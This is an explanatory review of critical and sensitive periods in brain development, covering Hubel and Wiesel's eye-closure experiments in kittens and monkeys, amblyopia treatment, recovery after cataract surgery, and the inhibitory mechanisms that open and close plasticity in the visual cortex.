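# Critical periods, developmental plasticity and curricula in biological learning

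## What is a critical period, and how can one be recognised?

A critical period is a limited span of life, usually early, when an animal needs a particular kind of experience to develop an ability, or when experience permanently alters a brain circuit. Closing one eye of a young kitten for some weeks damages its sight through that eye, but the same closure begun a few months later has almost no effect. Biologists and psychologists have described similar spans in hearing, bird song, attachment to a parent and human language, but they disagree about how many of these should be called critical periods.

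The idea of a critical period became widely known through the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's work on imprinting, the strong attachment that many young birds form after brief exposure to a parent or a substitute. Lorenz held that such learning happens only in a short, sharply bounded part of life and that later experience cannot undo it. Neither claim fully held up even for imprinting, according to *New Advances in Understanding Sensitive Periods in Brain Development* (Thomas and Johnson, 2008). Chicks that meet no suitable object stay ready to imprint for longer, and under some conditions experimenters can reverse the attachment. Most researchers then adopted the less strict term "sensitive period", but "critical period" remained in use, and the two terms now overlap in meaning.

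### Neurons, synapses and plasticity

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in the brain. A neuron sends signals along a fibre called the axon and receives signals from other neurons mostly on branching extensions called dendrites. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse. Activity at an excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and activity at an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. A single neuron in the visual cortex may have 10,000 to 30,000 incoming synapses, according to *Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987).

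Much of the evidence on critical periods comes from the primary visual cortex, the first part of the brain's outer layer to receive signals from the eyes. Each half receives input from both eyes about the opposite half of the visual scene, so experimenters can measure how the balance between the two eyes' inputs shifts when one eye has seen less than the other. Physiologists also know in detail how neurons there normally respond to edges, movement and depth, so they can easily detect abnormal responses.

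Plasticity is a nervous system's ability to change with experience. In *Mechanisms of learning and plasticity in childhood and adolescence*, Fandakova and Hartley (2020) stress that these changes must persist. The changes include the gain or loss of synapses, the strengthening or weakening of existing ones, and the reorganisation of whole networks. Under a common rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron regularly fires just before the receiving one and so helps to make it fire. Synapses that repeatedly fail to help in this way weaken, and some disappear.

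Adults have plasticity too, which is why they can still learn new faces. Knudsen (2004) points out in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* that plasticity stays high throughout life in parts of the hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. A claim about a critical period is therefore always about a particular circuit or ability and a particular kind of experience.

### Critical and sensitive periods

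Knudsen gives the most widely cited definitions. A sensitive period is any limited span of development in which experience has an unusually strong effect on the brain. A critical period is a sensitive period whose effects are irreversible, even if normal experience is later restored. Knudsen's example of a critical period comes from the monkey's visual cortex. If one eye stays closed during a monkey's first months, the cortex's input layer comes to respond mainly to the open eye, and opening the closed eye after the period has ended does not restore the normal pattern. Knudsen's example of a sensitive period that is not critical comes from barn owls. Young owls reared with altered hearing or vision develop a distorted map of where sounds come from, but they can regain a normal map as adults once their hearing and vision are normal again and their surroundings are rich enough.

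Other authors distinguish critical periods from sensitive periods differently. *Prenatal influences on postnatal neuroplasticity* separates them by how much plasticity remains afterwards, with almost none after a critical period and some after a sensitive one. Epidemiologists define the terms by risk. In *The relationship between type, timing and duration of exposure*, a study of childhood adversity in three British cohorts, an exposure outside a critical period carries no excess risk, while one outside a sensitive period carries a smaller excess than one within it. Some language researchers use "critical period" for any shortfall in adult learners, whatever its cause. *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* acknowledges that the field still has no agreed distinction.

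The disagreement affects how particular cases are classified. Knudsen classes the imprinting period as critical because the preference does not change after the period ends, but by the same criterion, the reversals that Thomas and Johnson report would make it only sensitive. Irreversibility is also hard to establish, because it can only be judged by the remedies people have tried. It is most useful to reserve "critical period" for periods when experience is necessary or has a permanent effect, and "sensitive period" for periods when experience has an unusually strong effect but later experience still has some.

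Either kind of period has an onset, a peak and a closure, after which the same experience no longer has the same effect. Mice open their eyes about 13 days after birth. *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal- and Lateral-Eyed Mammals With Induced-Binocular Vision Dysfunction* reports that their sensitivity to having one eye closed peaks near day 28 and that the period closes between days 35 and 40. *Epigenetic regulation of brain development, plasticity, and response to early-life stress* gives the whole period as days 26 to 32. The start and end dates depend partly on how small an effect researchers still count.

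The onset of a critical period is more contested than its closure. Knudsen lists three conditions for onset: the circuit must receive reliable information, it must have enough excitatory and inhibitory connections to process that information, and the cellular machinery for change must be active. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, doubt that the visual cortex has an onset in this sense. Spontaneous activity in the retina already shapes the cortex before the eyes open, and they find it implausible that plasticity should stop at eye opening and resume a week later. They argue that plasticity only seems absent during that week because researchers measured nothing but the balance between the eyes, and that a critical period is distinguished only by its closure and the permanence that closure brings.

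An animal has many critical periods. *Critical period regulation across multiple timescales* (Reh, Dias and colleagues, 2020) charts peaks of plasticity at different ages in the mouse, from the areas for touch and hearing to those for more complex functions. Circuits for basic processing generally lose their plasticity before the circuits that build on them. In vision, the period for combining the images of the two eyes ends long before the period for recognising complex objects.

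### Experience a species can count on

Development depends on experience even though a missed experience can do permanent harm. To explain why, Greenough and colleagues distinguished two sorts of information. The first is available to almost every member of a species and has been throughout its evolution, such as patterned light, with its edges and contrasts, or, for human infants, the sound of speech. Genes therefore need to specify only the rough wiring of a sensory system, and experience can fill in the detail more finely than a fixed plan could. Greenough and colleagues called this *experience-expectant* plasticity. "Expectant" means that natural selection produced a developmental process that works properly only when the usual input arrives, not that the process involves foresight.

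Other information is specific to each individual: where food is, who is dominant in the group, which words the neighbours use. No species could have evolved to rely on receiving it at a fixed age, so animals must remain able to store it. This capacity is called *experience-dependent* plasticity. Language draws on both kinds of plasticity. Nearly every infant hears speech, and infants gradually lose the ability to tell apart sounds that their own language does not distinguish. Vocabulary differs between households, and people add to it throughout their lives.

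The evidence for the experience-dependent kind came largely from rats. In the standard experiment, some rats lived in groups of about a dozen in large cages with objects that the experimenters changed daily, while others lived alone in bare cages. The rats from the complex cages had 20 to 25 per cent more synapses per neuron in the upper layers of the visual cortex. Young adult and middle-aged rats also grew larger dendrites in such surroundings, so the effect is not limited to early life. Stress or exercise might have caused these differences. Chang and Greenough addressed this possibility by cutting the connections between the two halves of rats' brains and training the animals in mazes with an opaque contact lens over one eye, so that what they saw reached mainly one hemisphere. The neurons in that hemisphere grew more branches than those in the other, whereas a hormone circulating through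 the whole brain would have affected both.

Greenough and colleagues also proposed a mechanism for each kind. In experience-expectant development, the brain first produces too many synapses, and activity then determines which survive. In experience-dependent learning, new synapses form as they are needed. The first mechanism is now less certain. The Transmitter's *Rethinking how neural activity sculpts critical periods* describes reconstructions of mouse cortex in which the number of synapses increases with age, with little sign that a surplus is pruned. Yet Wildenberg, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, report that mice do prune excitatory synapses, on much the same timetable as macaques, and that only inhibitory synapses keep accumulating. The distinction between the two kinds of experience does not depend on the pruning account,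 and it suggests looking for critical periods in experience-expectant development. Growing up without patterned light can leave a lasting deficit, whereas someone who grows up without knowing the street plan of Lisbon can still learn it later.

### Withholding and restoring experience

To test for a critical period, an experimenter withholds an experience from groups of animals at different ages and for different lengths of time, restores normal conditions, and measures the remaining deficit. If six weeks without patterned light do equal harm at any age, the deprivation causes damage but there is no special period. If the same deprivation does more harm early than late, the early span is at least a sensitive period, and if the early harm persists after a long return to normal conditions, the span is a candidate for a critical period. Age and duration need separate control because an animal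 kept in the dark from birth to six months differs from one kept there from birth to two months both in how much it missed and in how old it was when the lights came on.

Researchers cannot deliberately deprive children of vision, but illness sometimes does. Thomas and Johnson describe work by Lewis and Maurer on infants who were born with dense cataracts in both eyes and had surgery at between one and nine months old. Immediately after the operation, these infants could see only as much detail as a newborn, whatever their age. After one hour of patterned vision, they had reached the level of a typical six-week-old, and a month later they had closed much of the remaining gap with other children their age. Near-blindness had delayed this part of visual development without destroying the capacity for it.

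Deprivation experiments have side effects that can be mistaken for the effects of a critical period. Rearing animals in the dark disrupts their hormonal rhythms, their feeding and their mothers' behaviour, and in some species it injures the retina. Sewing an eyelid shut can lengthen the eyeball and cause short-sightedness. One useful control is to test the animals on a task of similar difficulty that uses another sense. Greenough and colleagues cite visually deprived rats that did badly on visual problems but normally on comparable non-visual ones. The choice of "normal conditions" also matters, because the barn owls recovered in a rich environment but not in a poor one. A failure to recover in a bare cage is therefore weak evidence that recovery is impossible.

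Performance, too, can mislead about the underlying circuit. Children whose eyes were misaligned in infancy may judge depth very well from other cues, and only a specific test of stereoscopic vision (depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images) reveals the deficit. Tests can also miss a lasting effect of early experience. People adopted abroad as small children often remember nothing of their first language, and an ordinary comprehension test would find no trace of it, yet some relearn its sound distinctions faster than people who never heard it.

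### Speed of learning and final level

How fast people learn at a given age is different from the level they reach if they start at that age. Adults usually learn a new language faster than children in the first months, perhaps because they use conscious strategies and can draw on the language they already have. But people who start as children tend to eventually become more proficient.

Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, show that the final level people reach, plotted against the age they started, can badly misrepresent how their ability to learn changes with age. Suppose that the ability to learn a language stays constant until age 15 and then collapses, and that full mastery takes ten years. A child who starts at 5 gets all ten years at full capacity, but one who starts at 6 gets only nine, and each later start loses more. A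 graph of final level against starting age will slope downward from age 5, and a reader might conclude that something in the brain begins to fail then, ten years too early. Their simulations also show that a steady decline in ability from infancy and a sudden drop in late adolescence can produce indistinguishable final levels.

For the same reason, a late starter who reaches native level does not refute an age effect. That person may still have learned more slowly than a child would. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* adds that researchers disagree about what result would count as evidence of a critical period in second-language learning, and about how close to a native speaker is close enough.

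### Three explanations of one age curve

Even if sound measurements show that people or animals do worse when they have an experience late, at least three different processes can produce that pattern.

On the *maturational account*, the learning mechanism itself weakens because of a biological programme. Synapses become harder to form or remove, or the chemistry that allows change shuts down. Some linguists hold a version specific to language, in which children have an innate faculty for grammar that adults have wholly or partly lost. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) traces this version to Noam Chomsky.

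*Entrenchment* is resistance to change caused by earlier learning, with no change in the learning mechanism. A system well adjusted to one task may start further from the solution to the next than an untrained system would. According to Thomas and Johnson, earlier skills may also occupy the resources that a new one needs, and earlier learning may make the learner less able to notice that the environment has changed.

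Artificial neural networks let researchers study entrenchment without biological ageing. Such a network is a program made of many simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors, and the learning rate determines the size of the steps. The experimenter sets that rate, so it does not decline with age unless the experimenter lowers it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. The networks lost the first language almost completely, but traces of it persisted in their lowest layers, and they relearned it 14 per cent faster than networks that had never been trained on it learned it. Early experience can therefore have lasting effects without maturation, but this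 result does not show how much of the human effect arises that way.

The remaining possibility is that late learners get *less or poorer experience*. Someone who starts at 30 has fewer years left to learn. Hartshorne and colleagues also list less desire to sound like one's peers, more reluctance to make mistakes and fewer chances to be immersed among native speakers. Tenenbaum told MIT News that at about 17 or 18 people in many societies leave home, start full-time work or specialise in their studies, and that any of these could slow language learning without a change in the brain.

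Age and experience normally increase together, so researchers must separate them to tell which controls the timing of a critical period. Dark rearing lets an animal grow older without visual experience. Kittens kept in the dark for six, eight or ten months remained highly sensitive to the closing of one eye, long after kittens reared in the light had lost that sensitivity. A timetable fixed purely by age cannot explain this difference, though Knudsen notes that such periods eventually end even under complete deprivation. Premature birth gives an infant extra experience at a given stage of maturation. Reh and colleagues report that premature infants do not settle into the sound categories of their language any sooner, despite up to three additional months of hearing speech outside the womb. This suggests that maturation constrains at least when this learning begins.

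Finding a chemical change in the brain at the right age does not show which explanation is correct, because learning may have caused the change. More than one explanation can also be true, as when experience triggers the biological events that then stabilise a circuit. Differences in the quality of experience are the hardest to control for in people. Hartshorne and colleagues separately analysed learners who had spent at least 90 per cent of their lives since first exposure in an English-speaking country, but even there a child in a playground and an adult in an office hear and have to produce rather different English.

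## What happens to vision when one eye is closed early in life?

In the early 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel, physiologists at Harvard Medical School, began closing kittens' eyes to learn how far the wiring of the visual cortex depends on seeing. Doctors already knew that children born with a cataract, a clouding of the lens, often had poor sight for life even after a surgeon removed it. Wiesel and Hubel sewed the kittens' eyelids shut, which let in some light but hid the shapes of objects. At first they closed only one eye, using the other as a control. Wiesel (1981), in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, called this choice fortunate because closing one eye changed the cortex more than closing both.

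### One eye closed, or both

In a normal cat, 84 per cent of the neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to either eye, according to *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022). Kittens that spent their first three months with one eye closed were blind in that eye when the experimenters opened it, and very few of their cortical neurons responded to it. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that over 98 per cent of neurons did not respond to the closed eye. Three months of closure had no such effect on an adult cat, though the first report included only one.

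The eye looked healthy, so the fault had to lie further along the visual pathway. Signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, and then enter the cortex mainly at the fourth of its six layers. In monkeys reared with one eye closed, the relay neurons serving that eye were smaller than normal but just as numerous, and they responded briskly. Wiesel concluded that the connections from the relay to the cortex had become less effective.

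To see these connections, the Harvard group injected a radioactive amino acid into one eye. Nerve cells carried it along the pathway to the cortex, where it marked the places that received that eye's signals. In a normal monkey, the inputs from the left and right eyes form alternating bands about half a millimetre wide, called ocular dominance columns. In a monkey whose right eye had stayed closed for 18 months from the age of two weeks, the left eye's bands had spread and the right eye's had shrunk to narrow strips. Most of the affected neurons had therefore switched to the open eye rather than falling silent.

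Wiesel and Hubel's *Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens* reports on kittens that had both eyes closed for three months. Of 139 neurons in the visual cortex, 41 per cent responded normally, 32 per cent responded abnormally and 27 per cent did not respond. If pathways wasted away merely because nothing used them, almost the whole visual cortex should have been unresponsive.

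A closed eye therefore loses most of its influence only if the other eye is working. The usual explanation is that axons carrying signals from the two eyes compete for influence over the same cortical neurons. When an edge passes in front of the open eye, many of its axons fire together and make a cortical neuron fire, so by Hebb's rule their synapses strengthen. The closed eye's axons fire out of step with the neuron, and their synapses weaken. With both eyes closed, neither set of axons has this advantage.

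Hubel and Wiesel also covered kittens' eyes alternately, so that both eyes got plenty of use but never at the same time. According to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, almost every neuron came to respond to only one eye. Disuse cannot explain this loss, since both eyes had been in use. A neuron seems to keep its connections to both eyes only if they regularly see the same thing at once.

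Another kitten had its right eye closed for its first three months and its left eye closed for the next three. Afterwards, the left eye still drove most neurons, although closing an eye at that age caused marked harm in kittens that had previously seen normally with both eyes. Wiesel and Hubel took this as further evidence that the pathways from the two eyes depend on each other. By the time the left eye was closed, the right eye had too few working connections to displace it.

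### Putting a number on ocular dominance

Hubel and Wiesel sorted neurons by ocular dominance, that is, by how strongly each responded to one eye compared with the other. *Neural circuits for binocular vision* describes their seven groups. Neurons in group 1 responded only to the contralateral eye, the one on the opposite side of the head from the recorded half of the brain. Those in group 7 responded only to the ipsilateral eye, on the same side, and those in group 4 responded about equally to both. The experimenters assigned the groups by judgement, and many later researchers calculate an ocular dominance index instead:

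ODI = (C − I) / (C + I)

Here C is the neuron's response to the contralateral eye and I its response to the ipsilateral eye. The index runs from +1, for a neuron that responds only to the contralateral eye, to −1, for one that responds only to the ipsilateral eye. Suppose a neuron fires 12 times a second when the contralateral eye sees a pattern and 4 times a second when the ipsilateral eye does. Its index is (12 − 4) / (12 + 4) = 0.5. If the contralateral eye then stays closed for some days and the rates change to 4 and 6, the index becomes (4 − 6) / (4 + 6) = −0.2. A shift like this in the average index of many neurons is the standard evidence of plasticity in the visual cortex.

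The index depends only on the ratio of the two responses. If both had halved, to 6 and 2, the index would have stayed at 0.5, and an experimenter who relied on it alone would have missed the change.

*Against cortical reorganisation* emphasises that ocular dominance is a matter of degree even in a normal cat. Much of the shift after deprivation could therefore come from existing connections strengthening and weakening, although the widened bands in monkeys show that axons can also spread into new territory.

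### Opening the closed eye again

Wiesel and Hubel next tested whether normal vision could repair the damage. They closed one eye of six kittens and both eyes of a seventh for the first three months of life, then opened one closed eye in each and waited 3 to 18 months. The first kitten seemed blind in the reopened eye. After two or three weeks it began to notice large moving objects, and after three months it could sometimes follow one for several seconds, but it still bumped into chair legs. When placed on a chair, it jumped down if its good eye was uncovered, but slid down, feeling its way with its forepaws, if that eye was covered.

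In four of the kittens, the experimenters closed the good eye when they opened the deprived one, to force the animals to use the deprived eye. These kittens recovered no better than the others. In one of them, after three months, 45 of 54 neurons still responded only to the good eye. The other nine responded to the deprived eye, eight of them abnormally. A second kitten showed much the same pattern after 14 months.

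Wiesel and Hubel could not tell whether lost connections never re-form properly or whether the kittens were already too old when the eye was opened. Later experiments pointed to age. Mitchell and Maurer describe a study in which Blakemore and Van Sluyters also opened the deprived eye and closed the other, but at different ages. When they did this at five weeks of age and waited nine weeks, the neurons shifted completely to the eye that had been closed first, but when they did it at 14 weeks of age, nothing changed. Monkeys showed a similar pattern, with a complete shift when the eyes were switched at three or six weeks of age and none at one year.

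An animal can also regain some sight while its neurons show little sign of recovery. Wiesel reports on a monkey that had one eye closed for only nine days, from day 21 to day 30, and then lived for four years with both eyes open. It slowly regained the use of the eye, but the eye's acuity was at most half that of the other. Most cortical neurons still did not respond to that eye. The monkey had developed a squint, which may have held back the neurons' recovery.

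### Timing in different species

The period in which closing one eye shifts ocular dominance varies greatly in length between species. The table combines estimates from Wiesel and from Mitchell and Maurer with the range for mice given earlier.

| Species | Most sensitive age | End of the period | Main evidence for the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | About 4 weeks | 32 to 40 days | Closure for a few days at different ages |
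| Cat | 4 to 5 weeks | About 1 year | No significant effect in four cats deprived from 12 months |
| Macaque monkey | First 6 weeks | About 1½ to 2 years | Some effect in a monkey deprived at 1 year, none in one deprived at 6 years |
| Human | First year | About 10 years for sharpness of vision | Children who developed dense cataracts at known ages |

Several of these dates rest on very few animals. In 1970 Hubel and Wiesel put the end of the period in cats at about three months. Mitchell and Maurer point out that this date depended on one animal, which had an eye closed from four months. It then spent a long time with both eyes open before the recording, so it may have recovered. In a later study, closing an eye at eight or nine months still shifted ocular dominance outside layer 4.

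The length of closure matters as well as the age. Before six weeks of age, a few days of closure were enough to produce a large shift in a monkey. Over the following months the same shift took weeks, and in the second year any change at all took months.

A neuron's preference for a direction of movement can also become fixed at an earlier age than its preference for one eye, called ocular dominance. Nigel Daw's group let kittens see stripes moving in only one direction while one eye was closed, then switched both the open eye and the direction. Most neurons ended up responding mainly to the eye that had been open last, but they preferred the direction the kittens had seen first.

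The severity of the damage differs between species too. Long deprivation reduced visual acuity in mice by about a third. In monkeys, 18 months of closure beginning in the first five months of life left the closed eye about 90 to 165 times less acute than the other. About 95 per cent of the fibres from a mouse's eye cross to the opposite side of the brain, and mice have no ocular dominance columns. Most recent work uses mice because they are convenient for studying molecules, but they reproduce only a mild form of the human disorder.

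### Amblyopia and patching

That disorder is amblyopia, poor vision, usually in one eye, caused by abnormal early visual experience and not by a present fault of the eye. *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction* distinguishes three causes: eyes that point in different directions (strabismus, or squint), eyes that need different corrections to focus, and an obstruction such as a cataract. In all three, the cortex receives unbalanced input from the two eyes. Obstruction often does the most damage. People with amblyopia can also learn to read more slowly and have poorer hand-eye coordination.

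Doctors first correct the cause where they can, with glasses or surgery. Then they often cover the better eye with a patch, much as the experimenters closed the good eye in kittens. In 1929 the ophthalmologist Claude Worth described 1,729 children with squints, many of whom were treated with similar methods. Treatment worked well in young children and soon after a squint appeared, but was "seldom successful" after the age of seven. According to Mitchell and Maurer, this remark led to the long-held belief that older children cannot be helped.

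Patching the good eye has drawbacks as well as benefits. In kittens, closing the good eye all day improved vision in the deprived eye but worsened it in the other, and the improvement often did not last. Both eyes reached stable, normal acuity when the experimenters covered the good eye for 50 to 70 per cent of each day and let the kittens use both eyes for the rest. Children treated early for a cataract in one eye also see finer detail with that eye if they have worn a patch over the other extensively. Yet among children who reach good acuity, those who wore the patch for fewer hours a day are more likely to develop stereoscopic vision, which requires the two eyes to work together.

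Evidence from adults contradicts a fixed limit at age seven. Some adults with amblyopia see better with the weak eye after losing the use of the good one, which suggests that the good eye had been suppressing the weak eye's existing connections to the cortex. Adults have also improved after practising fine visual discriminations, playing action video games or viewing displays that present a different image to each eye. Small clinical studies usually report gains of one or two lines on an eye chart, while randomised trials have found smaller gains. Mitchell and Maurer note much larger improvements in a 1957 study of hospital patients who wore a patch all day for six weeks and practised fixing their gaze on small targets. The apparent age limit may therefore be due partly to how intensively adults are treated, although no trial they cite tests this directly.

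### Sight after cataract surgery

A child born with a dense cataract in one eye is deprived of vision much as the kittens were. Surgeons remove the clouded lens and replace its focusing power with a contact lens or an implant. The psychologists Daphne Maurer and Terri Lewis, who also measured rapid improvement after surgery, followed such children for years.

An eye treated early and helped by extensive patching can reach normal acuity by the child's first birthday. From about the age of two it falls behind, because other children's acuity improves faster. Maurer calls this a "sleeper effect", in which deprivation in the first months damages a stage of development that has not yet begun. Stereoscopic vision normally appears at about three months, but depriving one eye prevents it from developing normally even if the deprivation ends at one or two months. Acuity is best when surgery takes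 place in the first six to eight weeks.

Results from children born with cataracts in both eyes partly support the competition account. If surgery comes after about 12 weeks, these children see finer detail than children who had a cataract in only one eye. But the pattern reverses for some more complex abilities. In one test, the viewer must report the overall direction of a field of dots in which some move together and the rest move at random. To do this, children treated for a cataract in one eye needed 1.5 times as many dots moving together as children who had never had cataracts, while those treated for cataracts in both eyes needed 4.9 times as many.

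Mitchell and Maurer suggest that when neither eye supplies patterned input, hearing takes over some of the higher visual areas. Brain scans support this idea, since sounds activate parts of the visual cortex in people treated for cataracts in both eyes but not in people with normal sight. One good eye may supply enough input to prevent this. So only the more basic visual functions are harmed less by closing both eyes than by closing one.

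Some children have surgery much later. Doctors operated on one Tibetan girl aged three years and eight months who had apparently been blind since early infancy. She first looked at an object six minutes after they removed the bandages and first reached for one at 13 minutes. By the end of that day she could avoid obstacles while walking, and on the fourth day she learned the names of colours.

Older patients recover some sight as well. Much of the evidence comes from India, including from Project Prakash, which provides surgery for blind children and studies how they learn to see. Patients who had surgery as older children or adults were confused at first, but over days and months their acuity improved and they got better at seeing faint patterns, detecting faces and picking out partly hidden objects. They found these objects easier to separate when the objects were moving.

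It is uncertain how many of these patients lacked patterned vision from birth. In one Indian group of 246 children, doctors could not establish whether 116 had had cataracts since early infancy, because no records existed from before the children arrived for surgery at an average age of nine. In another study, all ten children, aged 8 to 16, could see some patterns before their operations. Their cataracts may have thickened gradually, leaving them useful vision as infants. Their recovery shows what an older brain can do after years of poor sight, but it is weaker evidence of what the brain can do after complete deprivation from birth.

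Patients with a documented history are more informative on that question. Seven adults who had been treated for dense congenital cataracts in both eyes played an action video game for 40 hours over four weeks. Most then had better acuity and could detect fainter patterns and overall motion more easily, and the gains remained nine months later. None of these abilities became normal, and stereoscopic vision did not improve. The training may have strengthened the cortical signals or merely taught the players to use poor signals better.

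Such findings make it hard to defend a single age at which the critical period closes. Deprivation may stop doing harm at one age and treatment may stop helping at another. In monkeys older than nine and a half months, closing an eye could still shift ocular dominance, but switching the closure to the other eye had no effect on it. In people, acuity is vulnerable until about age ten, but some improvement remains possible in adulthood. The monkey and human results may differ partly because the first concern ocular dominance and the second acuity, since a person can learn to see better without any shift in ocular dominance.

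### Matching the two eyes

Gorzek and Trachtenberg question whether ocular dominance matters to vision. Stereoscopic vision is a major use of two overlapping views, but a neuron's ocular dominance does not predict how well it detects differences between the two images. A neuron that seems to respond to only one eye may detect them normally. Neither the presence nor the width of ocular dominance columns is related to depth perception. In amblyopia, the loss of vision does not correlate with the size of the shift in ocular dominance.

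One account is that early vision builds neurons that respond to the same features through both eyes. When a mouse opens its eyes, most of its cortical neurons respond to the contralateral eye, whose connections develop largely without visual experience. Responses to the ipsilateral eye appear later and need vision to become precise. Researchers recorded the same neurons repeatedly over several weeks and saw many that had responded only to the contralateral eye gain input from the ipsilateral eye. When the two inputs responded best to different patterns, the neuron often lost the weaker input. These gains and losses left binocular neurons that were sharply tuned to similar patterns through both eyes.

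Closing an eye creates an artificial mismatch, and the weaker input again loses. Gorzek and Trachtenberg therefore regard the shift in ocular dominance as a by-product of the process that matches the two eyes. Their account also explains the apparent lack of plasticity, mentioned earlier, in the first week after the eyes open. If the contralateral eye is closed during that week, its responses develop fairly normally, while responses to the open ipsilateral eye fail to strengthen. The cortex keeps its immature bias towards the contralateral eye, so the ocular dominance index barely changes despite considerable harm.

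Some older results also indicate that a shift in ocular dominance in the primary visual cortex cannot be the whole cause of blindness after early eye closure. In cats, removing the primary visual cortex and a neighbouring area only about halves acuity, whereas closing an eye early can leave it blind. One kitten had an eye closed early and both areas removed at four months. Its deprived eye recovered as slowly and incompletely as the deprived eye of a kitten with an intact cortex. The deprivation must therefore have damaged other parts of the visual system.

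The older competition account still explains several facts better. In cats, closing the second eye as well spares many of the first eye's connections. People generally have better acuity after early deprivation of both eyes than of one, and a previously deprived eye can improve greatly if the good eye later goes blind. The human findings are differences in sight, so they do not depend on whether ocular dominance has a function of its own. In mice, however, the contralateral eye loses the same amount of influence whether it is closed alone or together with the other eye, which suggests competition plays little part in that loss.

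The matching account also has difficulty explaining the timing. The way cats' neurons combine signals from the two eyes reaches its adult form at three to four weeks of age, but Mitchell and Maurer report that closing one eye can still disrupt it at ten months. If the shift in ocular dominance is only a by-product of matching, then matching must still depend on vision long after it first appears complete. Gorzek and Trachtenberg's criticism is strongest where researchers use the index to date when plasticity begins.

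## What opens and closes the critical period in the cortex?

On the standard account, the critical period for ocular dominance starts when one type of inhibitory neuron matures. It ends once inhibition has grown even stronger and several molecules and structures that limit change have appeared. Researchers have tested this account by altering one component of the cortex at a time, then closing one eye to see whether the period comes early, late or not at all.

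### Inhibition at the start

Inhibitory neurons in the cortex act by releasing a chemical called GABA, which they make with two enzymes. GAD67 works throughout the cell, while GAD65 is found mainly in the axon's endings and supports GABA release when the neuron is active.

*Local GABA Circuit Control of Experience-Dependent Plasticity in Developing Visual Cortex* (Takao Hensch and colleagues, 1998) describes mice without GAD65. When the experimenters briefly closed one eye of a young mouse, its cortex kept responding normally to that eye. Benzodiazepines, which strengthen GABA's effect on its receptors, restored the usual loss of response. Synapses in slices of the mice's cortex could still change in the usual ways, so the loss had been prevented by the lack of inhibition rather than by a general inability of synapses to change.

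*Critical Period Mechanisms in Developing Visual Cortex* (Hensch, 2005) adds that the benzodiazepine diazepam has this effect at any age. An adult mouse without GAD65 can therefore still have its critical period. Two days of the drug near the start of the deprivation are enough, even if they do not overlap with it. Diazepam seems to make the cortex able to change, while the imbalance between the eyes determines how it changes.

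Conversely, if ordinary mice receive diazepam, which strengthens inhibition, just after their eyes open, closing an eye shifts ocular dominance days earlier than it normally would. Weakening inhibition therefore delays the critical period, and strengthening it brings the period forward. These experiments are much better evidence that inhibition affects the period's timing than the fact that inhibition and plasticity develop at about the same time.

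Brain-derived neurotrophic factor (BDNF), a protein that helps neurons grow, also speeds up the development of inhibition. Huang, Kirkwood and colleagues (1999), in *BDNF Regulates the Maturation of Inhibition and the Critical Period of Plasticity*, bred mice whose forebrain made extra BDNF from soon after birth. By day 17 these mice had the adult number of PV cells, fast-firing inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin, and about twice as many as their ordinary littermates. Between days 23 and 26, the strongest inhibitory current the experimenters could produce in a neuron averaged 462 picoamperes in the BDNF mice and 279 in the littermates, while excitatory currents did not differ.

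The experimenters then closed the contralateral eye for four days, starting at different ages. In an adult mouse with normal vision, the cortex responds about three times as strongly to the contralateral eye as to the other eye. The table gives this ratio after the closure, so a lower number means a larger shift toward the open eye.

| Day the eye was closed | Ordinary mice | Mice with extra BDNF |
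|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.29 | 0.72 |
| 23 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| 28 | 1.24 | 2.6 |
| 39 | 3.03 | 3.12 |

At day 28, when ordinary mice were still highly sensitive, closing an eye had little effect on the BDNF mice, so their critical period had clearly ended early. It is less certain from these figures that it had also begun early, because the larger shift at day 21 was not statistically significant and each group contained only three to six mice. Hensch also cites a separate 1999 study by Hanover and colleagues for the earlier start.

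### Rearing in the dark

Light normally helps to start the critical period. According to *GABA through the Ages*, inhibition in the visual cortex triples in strength before and during the critical period, and rearing animals in the dark prevents this increase. Dark rearing also lowers BDNF in the cortex and delays the critical period, which is why the dark-reared kittens described earlier stayed sensitive for so long.

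If darkness delays the critical period by holding back inhibition, strengthening inhibition artificially should cancel the delay. Hensch reports that two days of diazepam, or a gene for extra BDNF, did so in mice that remained in complete darkness. Visual experience therefore affects the timing through a step that a drug can replace.

Evidence from people is consistent with this account but much less direct. Hensch describes postmortem samples of human visual cortex in which GAD65 and one type of GABA receptor took several years to reach mature levels. One component of the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory chemical, matured within nine months. The slower development of GAD65 and the GABA receptor better matches the long period in which children can develop amblyopia.

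### PV cells and a travelling protein

The cortex contains many kinds of inhibitory neuron, and several findings point to PV cells, especially a large variety called basket cells. These cells form synapses on and around the bodies of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, where they can strongly control whether those neurons fire. In cats, a single basket cell's axon can reach across neighbouring ocular dominance columns, so the cell is well placed to compare signals from the two eyes.

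The most specific evidence comes from mice with altered GABA receptors. Benzodiazepines such as diazepam act on several types of GABA receptor, which contain different versions of a component called the alpha subunit. Basket cells act mainly through receptors with the alpha-1 version. Geneticists changed a single amino acid in one version at a time, so that the receptor still responded to GABA but not to diazepam. When they changed alpha-1, diazepam no longer brought the critical period forward, although the period still began at its usual age. When they changed the other versions, diazepam still brought it forward. In separate work, ocular dominance plasticity was slower after researchers deleted a potassium channel that lets PV cells fire rapidly.

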